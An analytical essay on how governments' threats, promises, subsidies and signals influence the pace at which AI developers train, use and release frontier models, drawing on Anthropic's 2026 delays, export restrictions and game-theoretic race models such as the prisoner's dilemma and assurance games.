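# How government promises and threats affect the pace of AI developers

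## What AI developers decide, and how governments can affect it

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI models and decide when to use and release them. The large American ones include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments affect how fast developers train, use and sell such models through laws, orders, money and public statements. They can affect this pace before any law exists, because developers plan months ahead and act on what they expect.

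By late 2026 some developers were asking governments to use more of this influence. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on the industry, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a first essay on slowing down eleven weeks earlier, and no new law had followed.

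### The decisions behind "pace"

A developer accelerates when it brings forward the training, internal use or release of a model, and holds back when it delays, limits or cancels any of these. This involves five separate decisions. Most of the examples come from Anthropic's 30 November announcement, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

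1. When to start a training run. Pre-training, the first stage, can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic moved the start of its next run from November to January.
2. When to use a finished model inside the company, above all to build its successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone.
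3. When to release the model to the public. Anthropic paused the general release of some new models.
4. Which customers and countries get it, and for what uses. Anthropic refuses some military uses, and US export rules can keep a model from some foreign users.
5. How much staff and computing to spend on safety instead of capability. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and then more than 100 others.

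A company can slow one of these and speed up another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released updated versions of two of its top models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the training delay.

Government measures also affect some of the five decisions more than others. A ban on selling a model still lets the developer use it internally, where it can help build the next one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have its models improve their successors, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If that reading is right, a government that delays only the release date may do very little to slow frontier development.

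A delay of a few weeks matters because AI developers' leads are short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because US developers are usually a few months apart at most, and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that implies a smaller loss, which is that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of capability) halves every six to 12 months. Taken literally, this means a six-week delay would shrink a lead by about 15% if it halves every six months, and by about 8% if it halves every 12. The report adds that switching costs do not fade in the same way, since a business that has built Anthropic's coding tool into its systems will not drop it over one better rival.

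Some evidence suggests that AI developers lose revenue when they fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. thezvi considers this slow for the company and attributes it mainly to stronger models from rivals, though he also mentions seasonal effects and customers' problems with Anthropic's data-retention terms. Anthropic also reported $895.4 billion in contractual obligations (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026). Most of its income depends on how much customers use its models, so a late model delays income without reducing what the company owes.

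### Threats, promises, subsidies, signals and orders

A threat is a statement that the government will penalize a developer for doing, or failing to do, something. A promise is a statement that the government will give a benefit, or withhold a penalty, if a condition is met. A subsidy is a transfer the government actually makes, such as cash, a tax credit, cheap land or free computing time. A direct order has legal force and doesn't need the developer's consent. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off every customer to comply.

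The broadest term is signal, which means any act or statement from which developers infer future policy, whether or not anyone meant to influence them. Threats, promises, subsidies and orders are all signals too, and silence can be one. In early June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), President Trump had still not issued an executive order that could require developers to share new models with regulators before release. Developers planning a summer launch had to guess whether they would face that requirement.

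Threats and promises can be hard to tell apart in real cases. The difference depends on the baseline, meaning what the developer could have expected if the government had said nothing. Suppose a developer receives a subsidy of $200 million a year and expects three more years of it. If the government says it will stop paying unless the developer postpones a release, it is threatening a $600 million loss. If the subsidy was going to end this year anyway and the government offers three more years on the same condition, it is making a promise, even though the sum and the condition are the same. The distinction matters in practice because a government must act on a threat when the developer refuses, but must pay on a promise when the developer agrees.

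A government's promise not to regulate is a promise in the strict sense only if it has a condition. For example, "We will not legislate as long as you test your models" rewards restraint and is backed by a threat of legislation. An unconditional assurance that no rules are coming is a signal instead. It encourages developers to move fast because they expect fewer negative consequences for doing so.

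Officials' public remarks can also act as signals or threats. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused an Anthropic co-founder on social media of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to shape rules so that they burden competitors (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). This was a signal and not a threat, because Sacks named no penalty or condition, but a developer could reasonably infer that the administration would look unfavorably on calls for regulation. A June 2026 post by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth is harder to classify. He boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever" (Fortune, 2026). The post described a penalty Anthropic had already suffered, but any other developer in a dispute with the department over terms of use could read it as a threat.

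The hardest case is a "voluntary" request from an agency that could compel. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the export restrictions, it announced closer collaboration with the US government on testing before release. Nobody formally forced it to, but the government had just shown that it could take the product off the market. A request from someone with that power contains a threat if they would probably respond to a refusal with an order. Some of the cooperation would probably have happened anyway, since developers were already working with government-linked safety groups in the US and UK in 2024. It is difficult to say how much without knowing what officials told the company in private.

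None of these instruments has a built-in direction. Promises and threats can each push toward speed or toward restraint:

| | Toward speed or wider use | Toward restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster federal permits for large data centres that qualify. | In June 2026 the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Anthropic added safeguards. |
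| Threat | In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful use. | US export rules expose a developer to penalties if it gives controlled technology to certain foreign nationals without authorisation. |

Two of the cells need a caveat. Lifting the restrictions fits the definition of a promise only if officials told Anthropic beforehand what would end them, although other developers may infer such a bargain even if they didn't. The February dispute was about how customers could use Anthropic's models, the fourth decision in the list above. Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The pressure to loosen these limits did not necessarily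 speed up the release of any model.

### Why the cause of a delay is hard to establish

Developers often miss their own release dates for reasons unrelated to governments. Anthropic had planned to release Opus 3.5 in 2024, but its CEO, Dario Amodei, later said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* also described reports of delays and disappointing results at OpenAI and Google, and the explanations offered were technical. A model that is late in a year of heavy regulation may also be late for technical reasons, or because of an accident, a shortage of chips, or a wish for good publicity.

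The effect of a policy on a developer's timing is the date on which the developer acted minus the date on which it would have acted without the policy. Nobody can observe the second date. Even a full account of what happened can mislead, because causes of delay can overlap. Suppose that on the planned release date, engineers start repairing a safety flaw, which takes *f* weeks, and the government starts a review, which takes *r* weeks. The release is delayed by whichever takes longer, so the review adds max(*f*, *r*) − *f* weeks. If the repair takes six weeks and the review takes four, the review adds nothing, even though the company could truthfully say it waited four weeks for officials. An eight-week review would add two weeks. If the review cannot begin until the repair is finished, it adds its full length.

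Amodei said that no security incident lay behind Anthropic's delay in autumn 2026 and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. Five weeks earlier, the company had told investors of a delay of more than a month to protect its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) against theft. The commentator Tech Trenches infers that these are the same delay, which is likely. He suspects a publicity motive, because nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. He concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the date probably did move. Anthropic could also have wanted to soften or forestall future law.

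The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement, reported by WPXI, does not settle the question either. Investors may have seen the delay as good publicity, but a large index provider was also adding the stock that day, so funds that track the index had to buy it.

### What would count as evidence

Timing is most useful for showing that a government measure caused a change when the change starts and stops with the measure. Access to Fable 5 ended when the government issued its order and returned the day after the restrictions ended, which leaves little room for another explanation. When developers only expect a law, there are no such dates to compare. Vague announcements make the cause even harder to identify. In September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed slowing down, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*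 noted that none of them had named a model that would be released later than planned.

A comparison with a place or company that the policy does not affect can substitute for the missing date. Suppose a developer's models used to reach country A two weeks after their American release, but the lag grew to eight weeks after A adopted a new rule. Over the same period, the lag in country B, which has no such rule, grew from two weeks to five. The estimated delay from the rule is (8 − 2) − (5 − 2), or three weeks. This estimate is valid only if the two lags would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

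Rival developers make worse controls than countries do, because they react to each other. In a close race, a rule that affects one developer almost always affects its rivals too. If a rule delays one developer by six weeks, and its rival, under less pressure, spends two extra weeks on testing, comparing the two shows a delay of only four weeks. If the rival instead speeds up to take the lead, the comparison overstates the delay.

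Internal documents, such as dated schedules and the memos that changed them, come closest to showing why a company acted. Outsiders seldom see them, but Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate doesn't explain the company's motives, but the same kind of access could in principle show whether a company moved a planned date after a call from the US government.

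### What Anthropic told its investors about regulation

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the risks to their business, and they can be held liable for false statements. Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, contains more than 90 pages of risk factors. Several of them concern governments and the timing or reach of its models.

In the filing summarised in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's most concrete warning was that export restrictions like those on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June could recur, last longer or extend to other models. Anthropic also warned that future laws or executive orders could limit the deployment of models and bar it from serving customers with links to China. It expected tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries to let competitors in less regulated places develop and deploy faster. A rule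 can therefore hurt Anthropic even if it delays the company only a little, as long as it delays competitors less.

Other warnings are vaguer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company described AI law as changing quickly across jurisdictions, creating uncertainty for development and deployment. The company also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, since rules that follow a rival's accident would bind it too. Nolan reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, however the litigation ends. A government can thus reduce what a developer earns from a release without changing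 the release date.

Anthropic attributed the delay to a training run to its own decision to guard against theft, and warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In the same set of risk factors, the company blamed a government for taking finished models off the market, but it did not blame any government for the training delay.

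Risk factors in company filings are weak evidence of how large a risk is. Lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of, since an omission may bring a lawsuit and an unnecessary warning does almost no harm. "Could limit deployment" could describe a delay of two days or two years. Changes between drafts may be more informative than any single version. National Law Review compares companies' confidential drafts with their public filings, and Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June, before the export restrictions. A warning that appears only in later drafts suggests roughly when the company began to take a risk seriously, though the company may have added it because of a comment from the securities regulator, a change in the business, or a management decision about what to disclose.

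## Why a developer's pace depends on its rivals

A developer that holds back loses more if its rivals keep going than if they hold back too, so its best choice depends on theirs. A penalty that would slow a company without competitors may have no effect on one in a close race. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, helps work out how large the penalty has to be.

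### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers each have a model that is nearly ready. Each can choose Fast (release as soon as possible) or Hold (spend another three months on testing), without knowing what the other has chosen. The numbers below represent everything a company cares about, mostly profit but also accidents and reputation.

| | Developer 2 holds | Developer 2 goes fast |
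|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds | 6 each | 0 for Developer 1, 8 for Developer 2 |
| Developer 1 goes fast | 8 for Developer 1, 0 for Developer 2 | 4 each |

If Developer 2 holds, Developer 1 gets 8 by going fast and 6 by holding. If Developer 2 goes fast, Developer 1 gets 4 by going fast and 0 by holding. Developer 1 does better by going fast in both cases, and the same is true of Developer 2. So both go fast and get 4 each, although each would get 6 if both held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is reckless or badly informed. Talking doesn't help, because each would go fast even if it believed the other's promise to hold.

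Suppose the government threatens to penalise developers that go fast. The expected penalty, *P*, is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability developers assign to the claim that the government will impose it. Going fast then brings a developer 8 − *P* if its rival holds and 4 − *P* if its rival also goes fast. The payoffs from holding remain 6 and 0, respectively.

- If *P* is below 2, Fast is still better in both cases. The developers are poorer, but their pace doesn't change.
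- If *P* is between 2 and 4, holding is better against a rival that holds, and going fast is better against a rival that goes fast. This is an assurance game, and the developers can end up in either place.
- If *P* is above 4, holding is best whatever the rival does.

If developers think a fine of 10 has a 15% chance of being imposed, the expected penalty is 1.5, which is too low to change what they do. At 30%, the same fine creates an assurance game, in which each developer does better by slowing down if its rivals slow down and by racing if they race. At 50%, the expected penalty is high enough to stop the race.

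In the middle range, each developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold. If that probability is *q*, holding is worth 6*q* on average and going fast is worth 4*q* + 4 − *P*, so holding is better when *q* is above (4 − *P*)/2. A developer must therefore be more than 75% sure that its rival will hold if the penalty is 2.5, but only more than 25% sure if it is 3.5. A government can then slow both developers without raising the penalty, for example by inspecting them and telling each that the other has complied.

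A subsidy for speed works against the penalty. Suppose the government gives a benefit worth 1, such as cheap computing time, to any developer that goes fast. Going fast now yields 9 − *P* or 5 − *P*, so both thresholds rise by 1, to 3 and 5. A penalty of 2.5 can no longer change either developer's choice, and a penalty of 4.5, which was enough on its own before the subsidy, now leaves the developers in an assurance game.

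A penalty on only one developer, by contrast, doesn't delay the first release. If Developer 1 alone faces a penalty above 4, it holds and gets 0, while Developer 2 goes fast, gets 8, and releases its model at the earliest date. If the penalty is only 3, Developer 1 goes fast too, because it knows its rival will go fast and it would get 1 after the penalty, instead of 0 from holding.

The order of the two thresholds depends on payoffs that nobody has measured for real developers. The first threshold is what a developer gains by going fast when its rival holds (8 − 6). The second is what it loses by holding when its rival goes fast (4 − 0). In a market where coming second still pays well, the second threshold could be smaller than the first. A penalty between the two would then lead one developer to hold and the other to go fast.

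### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between Fast and Hold with a sliding scale and allows any number of teams to compete. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

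The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 10, this seldom changes who wins, but if *µ* is 0.5, it often does.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the real situation, since researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and taking a win from a rival is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs *ε* more risk of disaster. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, or *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

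If each team knows its own capability *x*, weaker teams cut more corners, and safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team matters. A leader with a margin of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest level it can afford, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. With *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

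| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely. But when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. At *µ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

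More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger grows when teams know how *capable* their rivals are, because a close rival is a reason to cut corners. Learning about a rival could help in the two-developer assurance game because there a developer learns whether its rival is *holding back*. A government that publishes which developers have complied with a safety rule may therefore do more good than one that publishes whose model is ahead.

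The model has no government, but we can add one by supposing that every team faces an expected penalty of *t* for each unit of safety it leaves out. The balance becomes *se*/*µ* = 1/*n* + *t*. With five teams that know nothing, enmity 1 and *µ* = 2, a penalty rate of 0.1 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. Even a small penalty helps here because teams can adjust their precautions gradually, whereas in the two-developer example a penalty below 2 had no effect. Real developers make both kinds of decision. They can extend testing by a week, but starting a training run is a yes-or-no choice.

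These results depend mostly on the assumptions that all the reward comes from finishing first and that precautions never help a team win. The second assumption is doubtful for current products, since customers also pay for models that behave reliably.

### Short races, long races and punishment

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost *c* in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at speed *s*, greater than 1 (*s* now stands for speed). In each round, two rivals share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish *W* rounds also wins a prize *B*. An unsafe developer has a probability *r* of causing a disaster and losing everything. Its conduct may also be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing in that round.

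In this model's population of 100 developers, the less successful tend to copy the more successful. No developer calculates its best choice. The model's purpose is to show which behaviour spreads.

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the other payoffs. The paper's standard example has *b* = 4 and *B* = 10,000, so with 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 per round. If we leave out the small terms and measure payoffs in units of *B*/*W*, two safe developers get 1/2 each and two unsafe ones get (1 − *r*)*s*/2 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets (1 − *r*)*s*, and the safe one gets 0.

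Developers as a group do better if all are safe when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But safe behaviour spreads only if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *r* to be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, everyone gains from speed. Above 78%, the danger is enough to make developers careful without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would all be better off if none did. Han and colleagues' analysis supports regulating a short race only in this middle range.

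The middle zone contains both games from the first example. If the chance of disaster is 60% and *B*/*W* is 12, the four payoffs are 6, 3.6, 7.2 and 0, which is almost the same prisoner's dilemma. When the chance of disaster is above 67%, the game becomes an assurance game, but unsafe behaviour still spreads until the chance reaches 78%, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. If the two-developer example is also tested with an even mix of safe and unsafe developers, the penalty would have to exceed 3, not just 2, for holding back to spread.

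Adding more developers widens the range of conditions under which they race against their own interest, because a single unsafe developer can win the race. Reciprocity doesn't help much. Han and colleagues included a strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, but it didn't change the thresholds in a short race.

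In long races, by contrast, developers care mostly about what they earn along the way, because the prize is worth little per round (only 0.01 in a race of a million rounds). The chance of being caught taking risks matters far more to them than the gain in speed. They usually end up behaving safely, sometimes even when the group would earn more by taking risks. In those cases, stricter monitoring makes the group worse off.

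In a follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher. In the middle zone, punishment generally reduced unsafe behaviour, even when it slowed the punisher a lot. Suppose unsafe developers are 50% faster, and punishment reduces both sides' speeds by three quarters of the unsafe developer's speed, which brings the punisher to a halt. The paper's condition then implies that punishers prevail over unsafe developers once the chance of disaster reaches 56%, whereas safe developers who don't punish need it to reach 78%.

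Punishment does harm when the risk of disaster is low. With a 10% chance of disaster and a 50% gain in speed from cutting corners, developers get a payoff of 0.675 each if they all cut corners and 0.5 each if they are all careful. Punishment that slows its target a lot and the punisher only a little still makes careful developers win, so the group loses the benefit of faster innovation. Government penalties resemble this kind of punishment because they don't slow safe developers. They could therefore be especially effective in the middle zone of risk and especially wasteful in the low-risk zone. Han and colleagues conclude that rewarding safe conduct is the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is.

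This warning about over-regulation depends on how the model defines welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers and excludes harm to the public. Including that harm would lower the chance of disaster at which caution becomes worthwhile, so the low-risk zone would shrink. The 78% threshold is also less secure than the 33% one, because it depends on the assumption that developers imitate each other. A few large companies run by people who plan ahead may not behave like a population of 100 imitators.

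### A shared danger and a private penalty

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries instead of companies. Each is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

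If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and bears a cost of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger, and in an assurance game (a "coordination game" in the paper) if the cost is larger. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if their shared cost is 10, and in an assurance game if it is 15.

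However large *c* is, a country does better to accelerate if its rival does, because both bear *c* either way and the slower one also gives up the 12. Fear of a common disaster can therefore make restraint possible but can't guarantee it, whereas a large enough penalty that falls only on a country that accelerates can. In the example with *c* = 10, an expected penalty above 2 creates an assurance game, and one above 12 makes the baseline pace best whatever the rival does.

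The same payoffs could describe two companies, except that a company's own *c* is probably smaller than a country's, because much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. So two companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma even when two governments with the same view of the danger would be in an assurance game.

Abraham and colleagues also study a race over many rounds, each of which ends without AGI with probability *p*. Until AGI arrives, a player earns *C* per round if both keep the baseline pace, and *F* if it accelerates alone. When both players fix their pace in advance, mutual restraint is stable if

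((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the numbers above and *c* = 10, a developer must earn at least 0.22 more per round from restraint than from acceleration if *p* is 90%, and at least 2 more if *p* is 50%. A small commercial advantage from caution is therefore enough when AGI seems far away, but the advantage must be nine times as large when each round has an even chance of ending the race. Players who can react to each other can also threaten to accelerate permanently once the rival does. This works only if they can detect what the rival is doing, so the paper emphasises ways of verifying restraint.

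The result depends on a large advantage for the first player and on both sides seeing the risks and rewards the same way. The paper acknowledges that latecomers might benefit from the leader's work, or that small accidents might cause a public backlash against whoever moved fastest. Either would weaken the reason to race.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that its author calls preliminary, treats the release date itself as the firm's choice, unlike the models above. A model's quality improves with development time, and the first of two firms to release gets the larger share of the market. Suppose quality starts at zero and closes the gap to its maximum at a continuous rate of 100% a year, while future profits are discounted at 10% a year. A firm with no rival would wait about 2.4 years and release at 91% of maximum quality. With a rival, if the first to release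 gets 60% of the market and the second gets 40%, Qi's formula predicts release in less than nine months, at about half of maximum quality. The effect is so large partly because Qi assumes that each firm knows exactly how good the other's model is and that market shares never change after release.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer in a prisoner's dilemma should be unwilling to promise to hold back alone, while one in an assurance game should be willing to hold back if the others do. Developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on which precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, provide a partial test of which game they are in.

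In its original framework of September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The pledge did not depend on what others did, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

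Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the outcome of 0 and 8 in the two-developer example, except that Anthropic claimed the public would lose too. Anthropic conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen", so the revision is evidence only of what it expected from its rivals.

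Anthropic (2026), the post that accompanied the revision, gave other reasons too. The company often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It also cited a RAND finding that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. A company without any rivals might have weakened its pledge for these two reasons. Anthropic also complained that governments had moved slowly on safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness. It had hoped that they would help to coordinate safeguards by the time the strictest ones became necessary. In the terms of the example, it had expected a penalty on everyone, but by 2026 it no longer thought one was close.

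Anthropic partly replaced the old pledge with a conditional one, set out in an appendix, to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Four revisions later, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still listed this appendix. A company that saw itself in a prisoner's dilemma would have no use for such a pledge, because it would want to go fast even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back. Anthropic is in effect claiming to be in an assurance game. That claim is easy to make, however, because the pledge requires nothing of the company until it decides that it is confident enough.

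OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

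The clause resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival, which did little to slow short races in Han and colleagues' model. It is also more likely to be triggered when there are more developers. If each of five rivals independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. But such clauses can also multiply the effect of a government measure, because a penalty that deters the least careful developer also removes the others' reason to lower their standards.

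Developers' behaviour fits the models less closely than their policies do. Qi recounts that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products. Armstrong and colleagues would expect this reaction to a rival's capability, although taking resources from other products is not the same as cutting precautions.

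### Trust as a reason to hold back

Developers also earn money by being trusted. A bank that builds an AI model into its systems wants it to behave the same way next month, and will pay more for a supplier that doesn't leak the bank's data. If trust matters enough to customers, the race is less severe than in the race models, because being careful helps a company win. Anthropic hoped for this kind of competition, a "race to the top", when it introduced its 2023 framework. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built comparable filters against biological weapons.

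The two-developer example can include the trust a developer earns by holding back. If that trust is worth *v*, holding back brings 6 + *v* against a rival that holds back and *v* against one that goes fast. Trust has the same thresholds as a penalty, so it creates an assurance game above 2 and makes holding back best whatever the rival does above 4. Trust and penalties also add up. Trust worth 1.5 and an expected penalty of 1 create an assurance game together, though neither would alone. If customers do reward caution, a smaller government threat can therefore be enough.

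The main reply is that trust counts for less as the prize gets larger and closer. Han and colleagues tested a version of their model in which an unsafe developer, once found out, loses its market income in that round and every later one. This penalty worked as well as perfect monitoring in long races but changed nothing in short ones, because the income was tiny compared with the prize. Which kind of race a developer is in depends partly on its own beliefs. A company that expects its models to build far better successors within two years has less reason to worry about losing customers in the meantime.

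Customers can also reward only what they notice. They can tell when a model gives wrong answers or goes offline, but they can't easily see whether its developer waited two weeks or two months before using it for internal research. This fits what happened to the race to the top. Rivals copied published frameworks and filters, and Anthropic found its own versions manageable, but it gave up on meeting the most demanding requirements alone. The desire for customers' trust is therefore more likely to make a developer delay the release of an unreliable product than the start of a training run or the internal use of a new model.

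## When a government's promise or threat is believable

In the two-developer example, a fine of 10 stopped the race when developers thought there was a 50% chance that the government would impose it, but had no effect when they thought the chance was 15%. This probability, the threat's credibility, depends on what the government will want to do when the time comes and on what it would lose by backing down.

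### Threats that would also hurt the government

Some threats are easy to believe because the speaker would want to carry them out anyway, as when a shop threatens to match a competitor's price cut. But carrying out many regulatory threats would hurt the government too. If it takes a popular AI model off the market, for example, it angers the people who use it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) points out that someone who threatens mutual harm has no reason to go through with it once the threat has failed, so the threat works only if they arrange beforehand to have a reason.

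Thomas Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and the buyer gains by giving up some of his freedom. A person makes a commitment when they arrange things so that they can't abandon a promise or threat, or would lose something by doing so.

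The bet is weak because the seller can offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer. A law that binds a regulator has the same weakness if developers can persuade the legislature to amend it. Vague commitments are also weak, because the other side can argue that the words don't cover what happened. And a commitment that the other side can't see only reduces the flexibility of the person who makes it.

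Schelling also argued that no threat is too large if people believe it, since nobody then has to carry it out. A threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe, like a threat of prison for overstaying at a parking meter. Threatening to shut down a developer whose models run in banks and hospitals may therefore deter it less than threatening a moderate fine.

### Time inconsistency

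A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. If everyone were sure that it would never build dams there, nobody would live there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost, and the government builds the dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses even if the government has announced that it won't build dams. A law against building houses there would solve the problem.

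The mathematics shows what the government leaves out. Let *x*₁ be what people do before a policy applies, *x*₂ what they do afterwards, *π* the policy itself and *S* the welfare of society. A government that could bind itself in advance would choose *π* so that

[∂*S*/∂*π* + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*)] + (∂*x*₁/∂*π*)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

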